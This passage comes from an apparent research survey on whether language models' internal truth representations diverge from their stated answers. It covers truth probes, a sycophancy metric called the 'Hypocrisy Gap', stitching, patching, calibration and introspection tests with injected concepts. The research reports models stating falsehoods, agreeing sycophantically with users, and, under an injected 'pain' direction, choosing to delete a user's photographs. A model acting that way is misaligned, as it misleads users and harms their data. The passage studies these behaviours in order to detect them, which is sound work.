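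The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected this difference, so the sign may have nothing to do with disbelief.

Training can also change what a model states without teaching it any false fact about the world. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version of each model learned from reactions written as if by a person who felt incapable, and another from reactions written as if by a person who felt capable. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option.

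Without an "I don't know" option, the "capable" and "incapable" versions answered about equally many questions correctly, differing by at most 2.2 percentage points. When the option was added to questions that both versions had answered correctly without it, the "incapable" version gave it 2.7 to 5.6 times the probability that the "capable" version did. The phrase "I don't know" was almost absent from the training data, so the models hadn't just learned to repeat it.

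The pattern resembles the separate result, since the model's knowledge survived a change in its statements. But Wu and colleagues inferred that knowledge from answers to a second prompt, without a truth probe, so the activations when the model said "I don't know" could have matched any of the three results. Their work on activations concerned the models' views of themselves. They found a direction linked to each self-view, and adding it to untrained models shifted the models' choices on a questionnaire about everyday situations by up to 30% to 60% of the shift that training produced.

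Wu and colleagues also put the self-views into prompts, which reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where only training produced the effects. A small model may therefore respond to training in ways that a test using prompts alone would miss.

### The Hypocrisy Gap

A single number for the distance between the two readings would be convenient. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, propose

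*H* = *T* − *F*

*T* is the truth score of a correct answer under a neutral prompt. *F* is a score on the same truth direction while the model explains its view to a user who has confidently given a wrong answer. For *F*, they average the activations over everything the model writes. They rescale *T* and *F* so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the test questions. For example, if the rescaled *T* is 0.5 and the rescaled *F* is −1.5, *H* is 2. They interpret a large *H* as a sign that the model represents the truth internally but is writing something else to please the user.

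Shiromani and colleagues tested how well *H* identified when three small models ended up agreeing with the user. The table compares *H* with *F* alone, reversed so that a low *F* score counts as a sign of agreement.

| Model | AUC of *H* | AUC of *F* alone, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.64 |

In Gemma and Llama, subtracting *F* from *T* worked slightly worse than using *F* alone, so the comparison with the neutral prompt did not help. All the scores for Qwen and Llama are fairly close to chance. The text that *F* averages over includes the model's final verdict on whether the user is right, so *F* may partly detect the answer it is supposed to predict.

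Another problem is that rescaling makes *T* and *F* each average 0, so *H* also averages 0, even if pressure from the user lowers the truth score on every question. We can use *H* to rank questions within one test, but not to tell whether the representation moved overall.

The name may also suggest the wrong conclusion. Both scores come from activations. If *F* measures what the model represents as true while it writes, a large gap means the representation moved with the statement, which is the merged result. Hypocrisy in the ordinary sense would require *F* to stay high while the model agreed with the user.

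Shiromani and colleagues acknowledge that their truth direction may be specific to one prompt template and that they used a single set of test questions. They raised the AUC to about 0.95 in two 7-billion-parameter models by adapting the sparse autoencoders to the same kind of data, but warn that the adapted autoencoders may not work on other kinds of deception.

### Why some representations move and others stay

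The studies seem to disagree, but they changed the models' statements by different means and trained their probes on different things.

| What changed the statement | Study | What the probe learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to judge incorrectly | Long and colleagues | The answer called for, separately for each prompt | Separate or merged |
| A role in the prompt | Sturgeon and colleagues | Truth of ordinary facts | Close to separate |
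| False information in the prompt | Slocum and colleagues | Truth of general-knowledge answers | Merged, except for implausible facts |
| Training on in-character answers | Sturgeon and colleagues | Truth of ordinary facts | Close to separate |
| Training on harmful advice | Sturgeon and colleagues | Truth of ordinary facts | Partly merged on some subjects |
| Training on invented documents | Slocum and colleagues | Truth of general-knowledge answers | Merged, except for implausible facts |

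Of these, the instruction to judge incorrectly is closest to the Lyon case, and its result remains open. The real conflict is between the results for the role and the false information, because both studies used prompts, ran them on Llama-3.3-70B, and trained their probes on general facts.

The results most likely differ because of what the prompts told the model. A description of Darwin gives no evidence that the aether exists, but a system prompt full of supporting detail about baking temperatures gives some evidence that 450°F is right, and a system that predicts text well should take it into account. Similarly, telling the Gemini model studied by Smith and colleagues that it was Qwen had a more lasting effect than telling it to pretend. If this explanation is right, an order to answer "Lyon" should leave the representation of Paris mostly in place, because the order implies that Lyon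 is wrong. This is only a prediction, though, and the experiments differ in other ways that could matter. Slocum and colleagues read layer 35 and used multiple-choice answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues read layers 30 and 56 and used plain claims. A clean test would change only the prompt and keep the claims, layer and probe the same.

Whether a change comes from a prompt or from training does not reliably predict how far the representation moves. False information in a prompt flipped the probe's output on most facts, while training on 300 in-character answers barely changed it. The scrutiny tests showed that training matters more for how long a change lasts.

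The layer and token position that a probe reads can also affect the result. If a later step replaces "Paris" with "Lyon", a probe at an early layer could show the separate result while one at a late layer shows the merged result, in the same model on the same question. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of city claims almost perfectly from layer 4, but Long and colleagues' probes at the last token before the answer stayed close to chance until about layer 9. The two studies used different claims, but a tester who reads only one layer or position could miss a representation that is present elsewhere. It is much safer to score every layer, both at the end of the claim and just before the answer.

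The type of claim matters most when choosing test questions. Representations of implausible falsehoods resisted change from both prompts and training on documents, and those of ordinary factual falsehoods hardly changed in the Qwen model trained on harmful advice. Capital cities suit truth probes, but a model's representations of them are also among the least likely to change. A small model that still represents Paris as the capital of France while answering "Lyon" might not keep its representation of a minor historical figure's mother tongue when it states a different one, even if it answers that question correctly every time under a neutral prompt. The test should therefore include less familiar facts that pass the knowledge check, and report their results separately.

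## Locating where the answer departs from the representation, and what instruction tuning changes

We can divide a model's work into two stages, encoding and readout. During encoding, the model processes a claim such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and its activations come to hold information about the city, the country and the "not". During readout, later steps turn this information into an answer such as "True". An instruction to state a falsehood may act at either stage. Readout can also fail under a neutral prompt, so that the model answers wrongly even though its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly.

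Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked the 8-billion-parameter base version of Apertus 1.5 whether negated statements were true. A probe on the model's activations separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The model's answers had a d′ of −0.88, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.27.

Laubrock calculated d′ from the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False", because the more probable answer was almost always "False". This bias toward "False" doesn't affect d′, so the negative value means that false statements tended to score above true ones.

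Apertus then went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues. Afterwards its d′ on these statements was 4.54, the highest value possible with 748 pairs of statements. Laubrock combined parts of the model from before and after fine-tuning to find out where in the model this training made the difference.

### Combining two versions of a model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. Model stitching feeds the activations from one checkpoint's lower layers, unchanged, into another checkpoint's upper layers. This can work because both checkpoints started from the same pretrained parameters. The table gives results for Apertus, which has 32 layers, on 300 pairs of negated statements. The highest possible d′ here is 4.15.

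| Lower layers | Upper layers | d′ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base (whole model) | – | −0.87 |
| Fine-tuned (whole model) | – | 4.15 |
| First 8 from base | Fine-tuned | 4.15 |
| First 12 from base | Fine-tuned | 1.33 |
| First 16 from base | Fine-tuned | −0.94 |
| First 8 from fine-tuned | Base | 1.21 |
| First 12 from fine-tuned | Base | 4.15 |

The model still gave near-perfect answers when its first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest were fine-tuned, but not when its first 16 layers came from the base model. The parameters behind the improvement are therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16, well before the final layers that determine the next word.

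Activation patching narrows the search to particular tokens. In one of Laubrock's experiments with OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it worked like this:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save its activations after layer 12.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt and, after layer 12, replace its activations at the tokens of the statement with the saved ones.
3. Let the base model finish, and record its answer.

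The base model had a d′ of 0.34 on its own and 2.59 with the patch, while the fine-tuned model had 3.09. The patch therefore transferred

(2.59 − 0.34) / (3.09 − 0.34) = 82%

of the improvement. Every layer above 12 and all the other tokens still belonged to the base model, so its upper layers could already use a well-encoded negated statement. Fine-tuning had changed the encoding.

| Layer of OLMo 2 | Share transferred by the statement's tokens | Share transferred by the tokens after it |
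|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

By layer 16, the tokens after the statement accounted for nearly all of the improvement, although they contained only a request for a one-word answer and the cue "Answer:". The pattern was similar when the statement came before the question, so it didn't depend on OLMo 2 processing the question first. The shares in each row needn't add up to 100%, because the effects of separate patches can overlap.

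In Apertus, the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23%, while the tokens after it transferred 96% by layer 10. So the same training stage mainly changed the encoding in one model and the readout in the other.

Both methods need careful interpretation. Stitched models sometimes score higher or lower than both checkpoints, so combining them has effects of its own. A patch transfers all the information that the chosen tokens have accumulated from earlier tokens by the patched layer. It therefore locates a difference between two checkpoints at that layer but doesn't identify the step that produced it.

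### Negated statements, where post-training improved the answers

Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. For negated statements, the probes scored between 4.31 and 4.54 in every model, before and after post-training, while the models' answers varied much more.

| Model | d′ of answers, base | d′ of answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
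| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The results for the Gemma base models are less certain because these models gave less than a third of the probability to "True" and "False" combined. On statements about diverse facts without "not", most base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes, and post-training changed the answers little.

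Laubrock concludes that the weaker base models represented the truth of the negated statements but didn't use it. The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and the country don't belong together. A probe trained on this set can therefore score perfectly by detecting the mismatch, even if the model never combined that mismatch with the "not".

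Another of Laubrock's probes suggests that this happened. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on statements without negation tended to rank false negated statements above true ones (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43), as it would if it detected only whether city and country matched. After fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way tended to rank the true ones higher (0.69 and 3.05). Fine-tuning may therefore have added the step that combines the match with the negation.

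A probe trained on plain and negated statements together would be a better test. A linear probe can't compute whether a statement is true from separate features for whether the plain claim is true and whether the statement negates it, so it would succeed only if the model had already combined the two.

### Authorship, where post-training made the answers worse

Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Probes separated human from AI text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries.

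The models' answers were mostly near chance, and some were clearly below it. Post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would lower an AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. Fourteen of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version showed a decrease, but only eight did so under all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried.

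The gap between probes and answers doesn't mean that the models knew who had written each text. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe, so vocabulary alone can indicate authorship. A probe trained on labelled examples can find such cues even if the model never connected them with AI writing. Several post-trained models instead treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the human messages in these chats contained more of them. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of how AI writes.

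Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved the answers in most of the models tested, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five pairs that Laubrock compared.

Most of the decline appeared at the supervised stage. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage, and OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50. Stitching together layers from the base and fine-tuned checkpoints traced the change to early layers. Replacing the first 8 fine-tuned layers with base layers restored Apertus's score, and replacing the first 16 restored OLMo 2's. The reverse combination in Apertus, with 8 fine-tuned layers below base layers, scored −0.50, worse than either checkpoint.

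From layer 14 onwards, patching the text's tokens had no effect in either model, while patching the tokens after the text transferred the decline. In lower layers, patching the text's tokens transferred part of the decline in Apertus (22% to 46% when they were patched into the base model) and none of it in OLMo 2. For negation, OLMo 2's encoding had changed more than Apertus's. Whether fine-tuning alters the encoding or only the readout therefore depends on both the judgement and the model.

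### Where an instruction acts

Laubrock mostly kept the prompt the same and changed the model. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, studied how changing the prompt affects a model's activations. They gave models from the Llama-3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families five yes-or-no tasks with 5,000 items each, on grammar, stereotypes, reasoning, world knowledge and people's beliefs. They placed the instruction before the text to be judged, placed it after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples.

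One set of probes was trained to predict the correct judgement from activations averaged over the text, and another to predict it from activations averaged over the model's output.

| | Text being judged | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spread in probe accuracy between prompts | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Correlation of probe accuracy with the accuracy of the answers | −0.15 | 0.62 |

Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly affect how a model produces its answer and hardly affect how it processes the text. The stability at the text supports this better than the correlation at the output, which is weak evidence because a probe there may simply detect the "yes" or "no".

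They also blocked attention from some tokens to the instruction. Accuracy fell by 4 points when only the text being judged lost access to the instruction, and by 58 points when all later tokens did. The models had scored about 66%, so the larger drop leaves them at about 8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing "yes" or "no". Most of their replies can't have been either word, so much of the drop probably comes from losing the answer format.

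None of these prompts asked for a false answer. The closest one swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". It too affected the output much more than the information about the text, as one would expect if an instruction to answer "Lyon" left the representation of Paris in place.

Instruction tuning had a similarly uneven effect. Tuned models held much more information about the correct judgement at the output than their base models did, but only slightly more at the text. The small difference at the text need not conflict with the changed encoding that Laubrock found in OLMo 2, because a probe's accuracy can stay the same while the activations change in ways that affect later layers, and because Waldis and colleagues used different tasks.

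### Wrong answers when the right one had some probability

A readout can also fail on open questions. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model chooses the first token of its answer. In one example, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 0.24 to "Saint", 0.12 to "St" and 0.13 to a token that begins another accepted name. These add up to 0.49, more than the 0.31 it gave to "Mos", the start of a wrong answer. But "Mos" was the most probable single token, so the model chose it.

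Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. The table shows how common these failures were in six of the nine instruction-tuned models they tested. The last column counts only the failures in which the model began with a token that couldn't start the right answer.

| Model | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | With a wrong first token, share of wrong answers |
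|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 10.2% |

The last column is the better guide. In about four fifths of the commitment failures, the model started with a token that could begin the correct answer but then completed a wrong one, such as "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is therefore little evidence that the model represented Adam Smith as a candidate answer.

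The paper's subtitle describes models that misfire "despite knowing the answer", which is too strong even for the failures in the last column. In these cases, Qwen3.5-9B assigned a probability of about 0.26 to the right answer and 0.44 to the wrong first token. When it answered correctly, it assigned the right answer 0.79 on average. The failures look more like cases where the model was uncertain and favored a wrong answer than cases where it knew the right answer and gave a different one.

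Instruction tuning doesn't explain most of the rise in commitment failures with model size either. In Llama base models, these failures rose from 18% of wrong answers at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 70 billion. Tuning did raise the probability the models assigned to their wrong choices. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.33 to 0.49 across the tuned Llama models and from 0.26 to 0.33 across the base models.

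Laubrock found a related effect by telling the models what share of the texts came from an AI. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the log-odds of "AI" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "human") should rise by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

for every text. The base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this increase reflects a general tendency towards extreme probabilities, since the post-trained models also differed more in how they scored individual texts.

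### Stated confidence and internal probability

Most users never see these probabilities, but they can ask a model how confident it is. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135.

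Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation between their confidence ratings and probabilities than base models (0.172 against 0.118, just short of a significant difference), but their stated confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. Zhang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.287 for tuned models and 0.191 for base models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. The ratings and probabilities of tuned models often cluster near the top of both scales, which leaves little variation to correlate. The prompts also differed, because only the base models saw two worked examples.

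Tuning doesn't always raise calibration error. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions on three sets of questions. Tuning raised stated confidence in all nine comparisons, but the calibration error of stated confidence fell in six. On school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 82% of the time both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 33 to 8.5 points. Calibration error can fall just because average stated confidence moves closer to accuracy, even if stated confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's answer probabilities became less well calibrated in all nine comparisons.

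Small models that process images show a wider gap. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that token probabilities detected a model's errors with an AUC of up to 0.99, while the same model's stated confidence was at chance. However, token probabilities are probabilities of possible outputs, so they don't separately measure what the model represents as true.

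### How training data can widen or close the gap

The supervised fine-tuning data may explain why post-training helped with negation and hurt authorship judgements. Laubrock searched the data for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. A search of a sample of the Apertus data gave a similar result. This is consistent with fine-tuning improving a readout when the data contain valid examples of the judgement, but a search can't establish the cause.

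Laubrock then changed the fine-tuning data directly. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations in every version of the experiment, and in most versions he added about 2,000 judgements of German news texts. The table gives the d′ of the resulting answers.

| Texts judged | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like the training ones | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
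| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Adding judgements about the topic of the news texts instead had almost no effect on the last three sets, so practice at judging texts doesn't explain the gains. Correct labels for news made the answers on chats worse than chance because the signs of AI authorship differ between the two. A probe trained on news in the base model ranked the chats backwards, and the fine-tuned model's answers on the chats had a correlation of 0.68 with this probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after random labels. Yet a probe trained on chats could still separate them by authorship almost as well in the fine-tuned model (d′ of 1.32) as in the base model (1.42).

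In this experiment, correct training data closed the gap between representation and answer for one kind of text and widened it for another. We don't know whether the official fine-tuning lowered OLMo 2's authorship scores in the same way, because training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce that decline.

Instruction tuning therefore affects the boundary between what a model states and what it represents differently for different kinds of statement. The same fine-tuning stage raised Apertus's accuracy on negated statements from worse than chance to near-perfect but removed most of its ability to judge textbook summaries. A tester should measure the gap between probe and answer under a neutral prompt, separately for each kind of statement, before adding an instruction to answer falsely. Otherwise, a gap caused by training could be mistaken for an effect of the instruction.

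## Asking the model to report its own internal state

Asking a model about its internal state is easier than reading its activations, which requires open weights and a probe, but the reply is another statement that the model may produce without using the representation in question. Suppose a small model gives the wrong answer "Lyon" as instructed, and a tester then asks whether it knew the right one. Anyone who read the instruction and the answer could guess that the model had represented the right answer, and the model can produce the same guess from the same text.

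A state can be present in a model's activations and affect its behaviour without affecting what the model says about itself, so self-report needs its own test. Han and colleagues found a similar gap between how models describe their personalities and how they behave.

A model can report its internal state correctly without having access to it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a language model that correctly identified the temperature setting behind a sentence it had just written, but a different model could infer the temperature at least as accurately from the same prompt and text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions. The answer must not be inferable from the input, and the model must represent its own state rather than just be affected by it. They re-examined an experiment in which models predicted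 labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers with access only to the input text predicted the labels just as well.

### Injecting a state and asking about it

When a model answers "Lyon", nobody knows for certain what an accurate report of its internal state would be, so researchers put a known state into the model. They first compute a direction for a concept, for example by subtracting the average activations for other words from those for "ocean". They then add this direction to the activations while the model reads or writes, as in steering, and ask the model whether it noticed anything and, if so, what.

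A "yes" has several possible explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question with nothing added (a sham run) | The model always claims to notice something |
| Add the direction, but ask an unrelated question whose answer is "no" | The direction pushes every answer towards "yes" |
| Show the model its altered answer with nothing added (a text-only report) | The model infers the change from its own words |
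| Add a random direction that disrupts the output equally | The model reacts to any disturbance |

A model can score well on detection just because the injection makes it answer "yes" more often, whatever the question. Suppose it claims to notice something in 60 of 100 runs with an injection and 5 of 100 sham runs, which gives a d′ of 1.9. If the same injection also makes it answer "yes" 60 times out of 100 when asked whether the Earth is flat, it may have detected nothing.

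Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a random direction usually disrupts the output less than a meaningful one of the same length, so matching their lengths makes the meaningful direction look more noticeable than it is. The remedy is to rescale the random direction until it changes the model's next-token probabilities as much as the meaningful one does.

### States that change behaviour but go unreported

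Ferrara asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether someone had altered their computation. Their answers distinguished real interventions from sham runs no better than chance (AUC 0.5007), while probes on two of the models detected the interventions with 75% and 96% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence after an intervention, and its stated confidence distinguished real interventions from sham runs with an AUC of 0.65.

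Those interventions had no particular meaning for the model. Ferrara (2026) repeated the test in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* with a direction that clearly affects behaviour. Other researchers had found this direction by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. They called it a pain direction, though whether a model feels anything remains an open question.

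Ferrara added the direction while a model read and answered one of 120 neutral tasks. In a new turn, Ferrara then asked the model whether it had noticed pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. All but the last three rows of the table combine results from three wordings of the question and four injection strengths. The last three rows come from a separate task in which the model chose between a button that deletes a user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp.

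| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports naming the injected pain, out of 1,440 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe accuracy, pain against sadness | 100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| The same, from the altered text alone | 58–62% | 72–74% | 62–66% |
| Deletes photographs, nothing added | not tested | 2% | 0% |
| Deletes photographs, sadness added | not tested | 20% | 29% |
| Deletes photographs, pain added | not tested | 44% | 80% |

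All four of Llama's reports of pain came from one wording at the highest strength, and the text-only control produced three under the same conditions. The probe read the activations just before the report began, so the information was present at that point, but this doesn't show that the model could use it there.

Training can make a model use the injected state when it answers. After training on 80 tasks, copies of the models named the injected state correctly on all 40 new tasks, although the visible text was the same in every condition. Ferrara also trained copies of the two smaller models on six directions and tested them on five new ones. With the question used in training, they named the new directions correctly at most 6% of the time and often reported sadness as pain. The training seems to have taught them labels for particular directions rather than a general way of reporting their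 states.

Continuing the injection while the models answered made little difference at moderate strength. Ferrara left the question and the reply unaltered, so these models answered after the injection had stopped, but even with the direction active throughout, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At the highest strength, the replies often turned into rambling self-criticism. Llama then named pain in 38% of reports about itself, but also in 38% of its judgements of a neutral passage that it took to be someone else's. Sadness and fear affected the self-reports more. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the models named the injected emotion more often when describing themselves than when judging the passage.

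The label "pain" is a weaker point of the study. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:" with the direction added, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. A model with good access to its state might therefore have rejected "pain" as a description. But it should still have reported some change, and in all 17,640 of its reports Qwen2.5-32B replied that nothing had changed.

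In one version of the button task, the injection made the model less likely to report pain. After Qwen2.5-7B had made a harmful choice, it named pain in 15% of reports when it only reread the conversation, which mentioned pain, and in 6% when Ferrara also injected the direction again. So if a model denied that it still represents Paris, that would be poor evidence that the representation is gone.

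### Noticing a change and locating it

Other experiments suggest that small models have some access to their own activations, provided the question doesn't call for "yes" or "no".

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, told Llama-3.1-8B that they might inject a "thought" at a certain sentence and asked whether it had detected one. After they corrected for its usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97% accuracy. They then asked unrelated questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", under the same injections. At that layer and strength, the injection raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the unrelated ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so a general push towards "yes"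 explains all of the apparent detection.

The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* reports the same problem in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and in smaller Qwen and Llama models, using "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as the unrelated question. A reader who tried Gemma 2 models found that for some concepts the answer to the detection question shifted before the answer to the unrelated one, while for others the two shifted together.

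A bias towards answering "yes" can't help a model identify where a concept was injected. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. The model could do both only when the injection was in the early layers.

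Their explanation is that the model needs enough layers after the injection to turn it into an answer. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence, but the answer took longer to form. In a version with five sentences, applying the model's final output step to its intermediate activations gave the right sentence number 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% by layer 20. Meanwhile, the disturbance faded from layer to layer.

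Other researchers have found the same ability in more models. *Introspection via localization* reports above-chance accuracy from about 1 billion parameters, with larger models doing better. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports the ability in models as small as 2 billion parameters. Training on examples improved it in models of 3 and 8 billion. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and Kitts (2026) disturbed the activations of some sentences with meaningless noise and had eight models of 8 to 36 billion parameters identify those sentences. The models often did so perfectly.

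These results are sound, but finding the altered sentence may not require much introspection. The prompts used by Hahami and colleagues and in *Introspection via localization* began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model only had to supply a number. A reader of the forum post found that asking Qwen2.5-14B which sentence was "abstract" identified the altered one at least as well as asking about the injection, while asking which sentence it preferred gave chance accuracy. Perhaps the injection just makes one sentence stand out, and any question about an unusual sentence will identify it.

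Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that an injection easily leaves a trace of its location. They injected into one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one from the activations at the end of the prompt. Even in an untrained 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with random parameters, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% with shuffled labels. This is possible because attention passes information forward whatever the parameters are.

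The model took much longer to learn to report the injection. Early in pretraining, the probe was already right 98% of the time while the model's own answers were at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 90% of the time when the injection was at the first layer, but only 38% when it was at layer 6.

The injection layer probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the pain experiment. Ferrara injected at layer 16 in the two smaller models, which is too late for Llama to locate an injection. Moving the injection to layer 8 made Llama choose "sadness" over "fear" 18 percentage points more often after a sadness injection, but it still didn't make either model choose "pain".

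The prompt also affects what a model reports. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections in its answers although its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detecting them. Those signs faded in the last layers. Adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Two of Ferrara's three wordings mentioned that an intervention was possible, but none came with such a document, so the same models might report more of their internal state with other prompts.

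Noticing a disturbance is also easier than identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion. Some of the detection remained after they controlled for a bias towards answering "yes", but 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses at the concept were "apple". A boundary test requires the content, such as whether the model represents Paris or Lyon, and these models could often report only that something was unusual.

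Anthropic's work on much larger models suggests why a model can report some of its states and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can put only a small part of its activations into words. The researchers found this part by measuring how changes in the activations affect, on average across many texts, which words the model goes on to produce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. They then split the directions for individual concepts into a reportable part, typically 6% to 7% of a direction's variance, and the remainder. When the model had silently chosen an item such as a sport, swapping the reportable part for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, with both changes scaled to the same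 size. If small models work similarly, a probe could read a representation of Paris that the model cannot report.

### Asking for a number

A tester can ask a model to rate a state from 0 to 9 instead of asking what it notices. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight instruction-tuned models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 ten-turn conversations per model. At every turn, they asked for the rating in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect later turns.

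The researchers read each probe twice, over the model's last reply before the question and at the first token of its answer. A tester wants the rating to match the earlier reading, but the two were only weakly related. Over ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus went up while the probe scores went down. Where a rating and a probe had a significant positive relationship, the earlier reading explained 2% of the variation in the ratings and the later one explained 14%.

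Asking the question therefore seems to have changed the state. The probe score shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far, so mentioning feelings isn't the cause. The size of the shift is hard to interpret, because part of it may come from how the probes respond to any short request for a number. The later reading also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give.

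Steering gave better evidence that the ratings depend on the activations. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the ratings weren't specific to the state being rated. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's ratings of itself also largely followed its ratings of the user. Larger models did no better at matching the earlier reading or at telling one state from another.

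In a boundary test, the tester should therefore record the activations before asking the model anything about itself, and should ask those questions in a copy of the conversation.

### Denials of sentience

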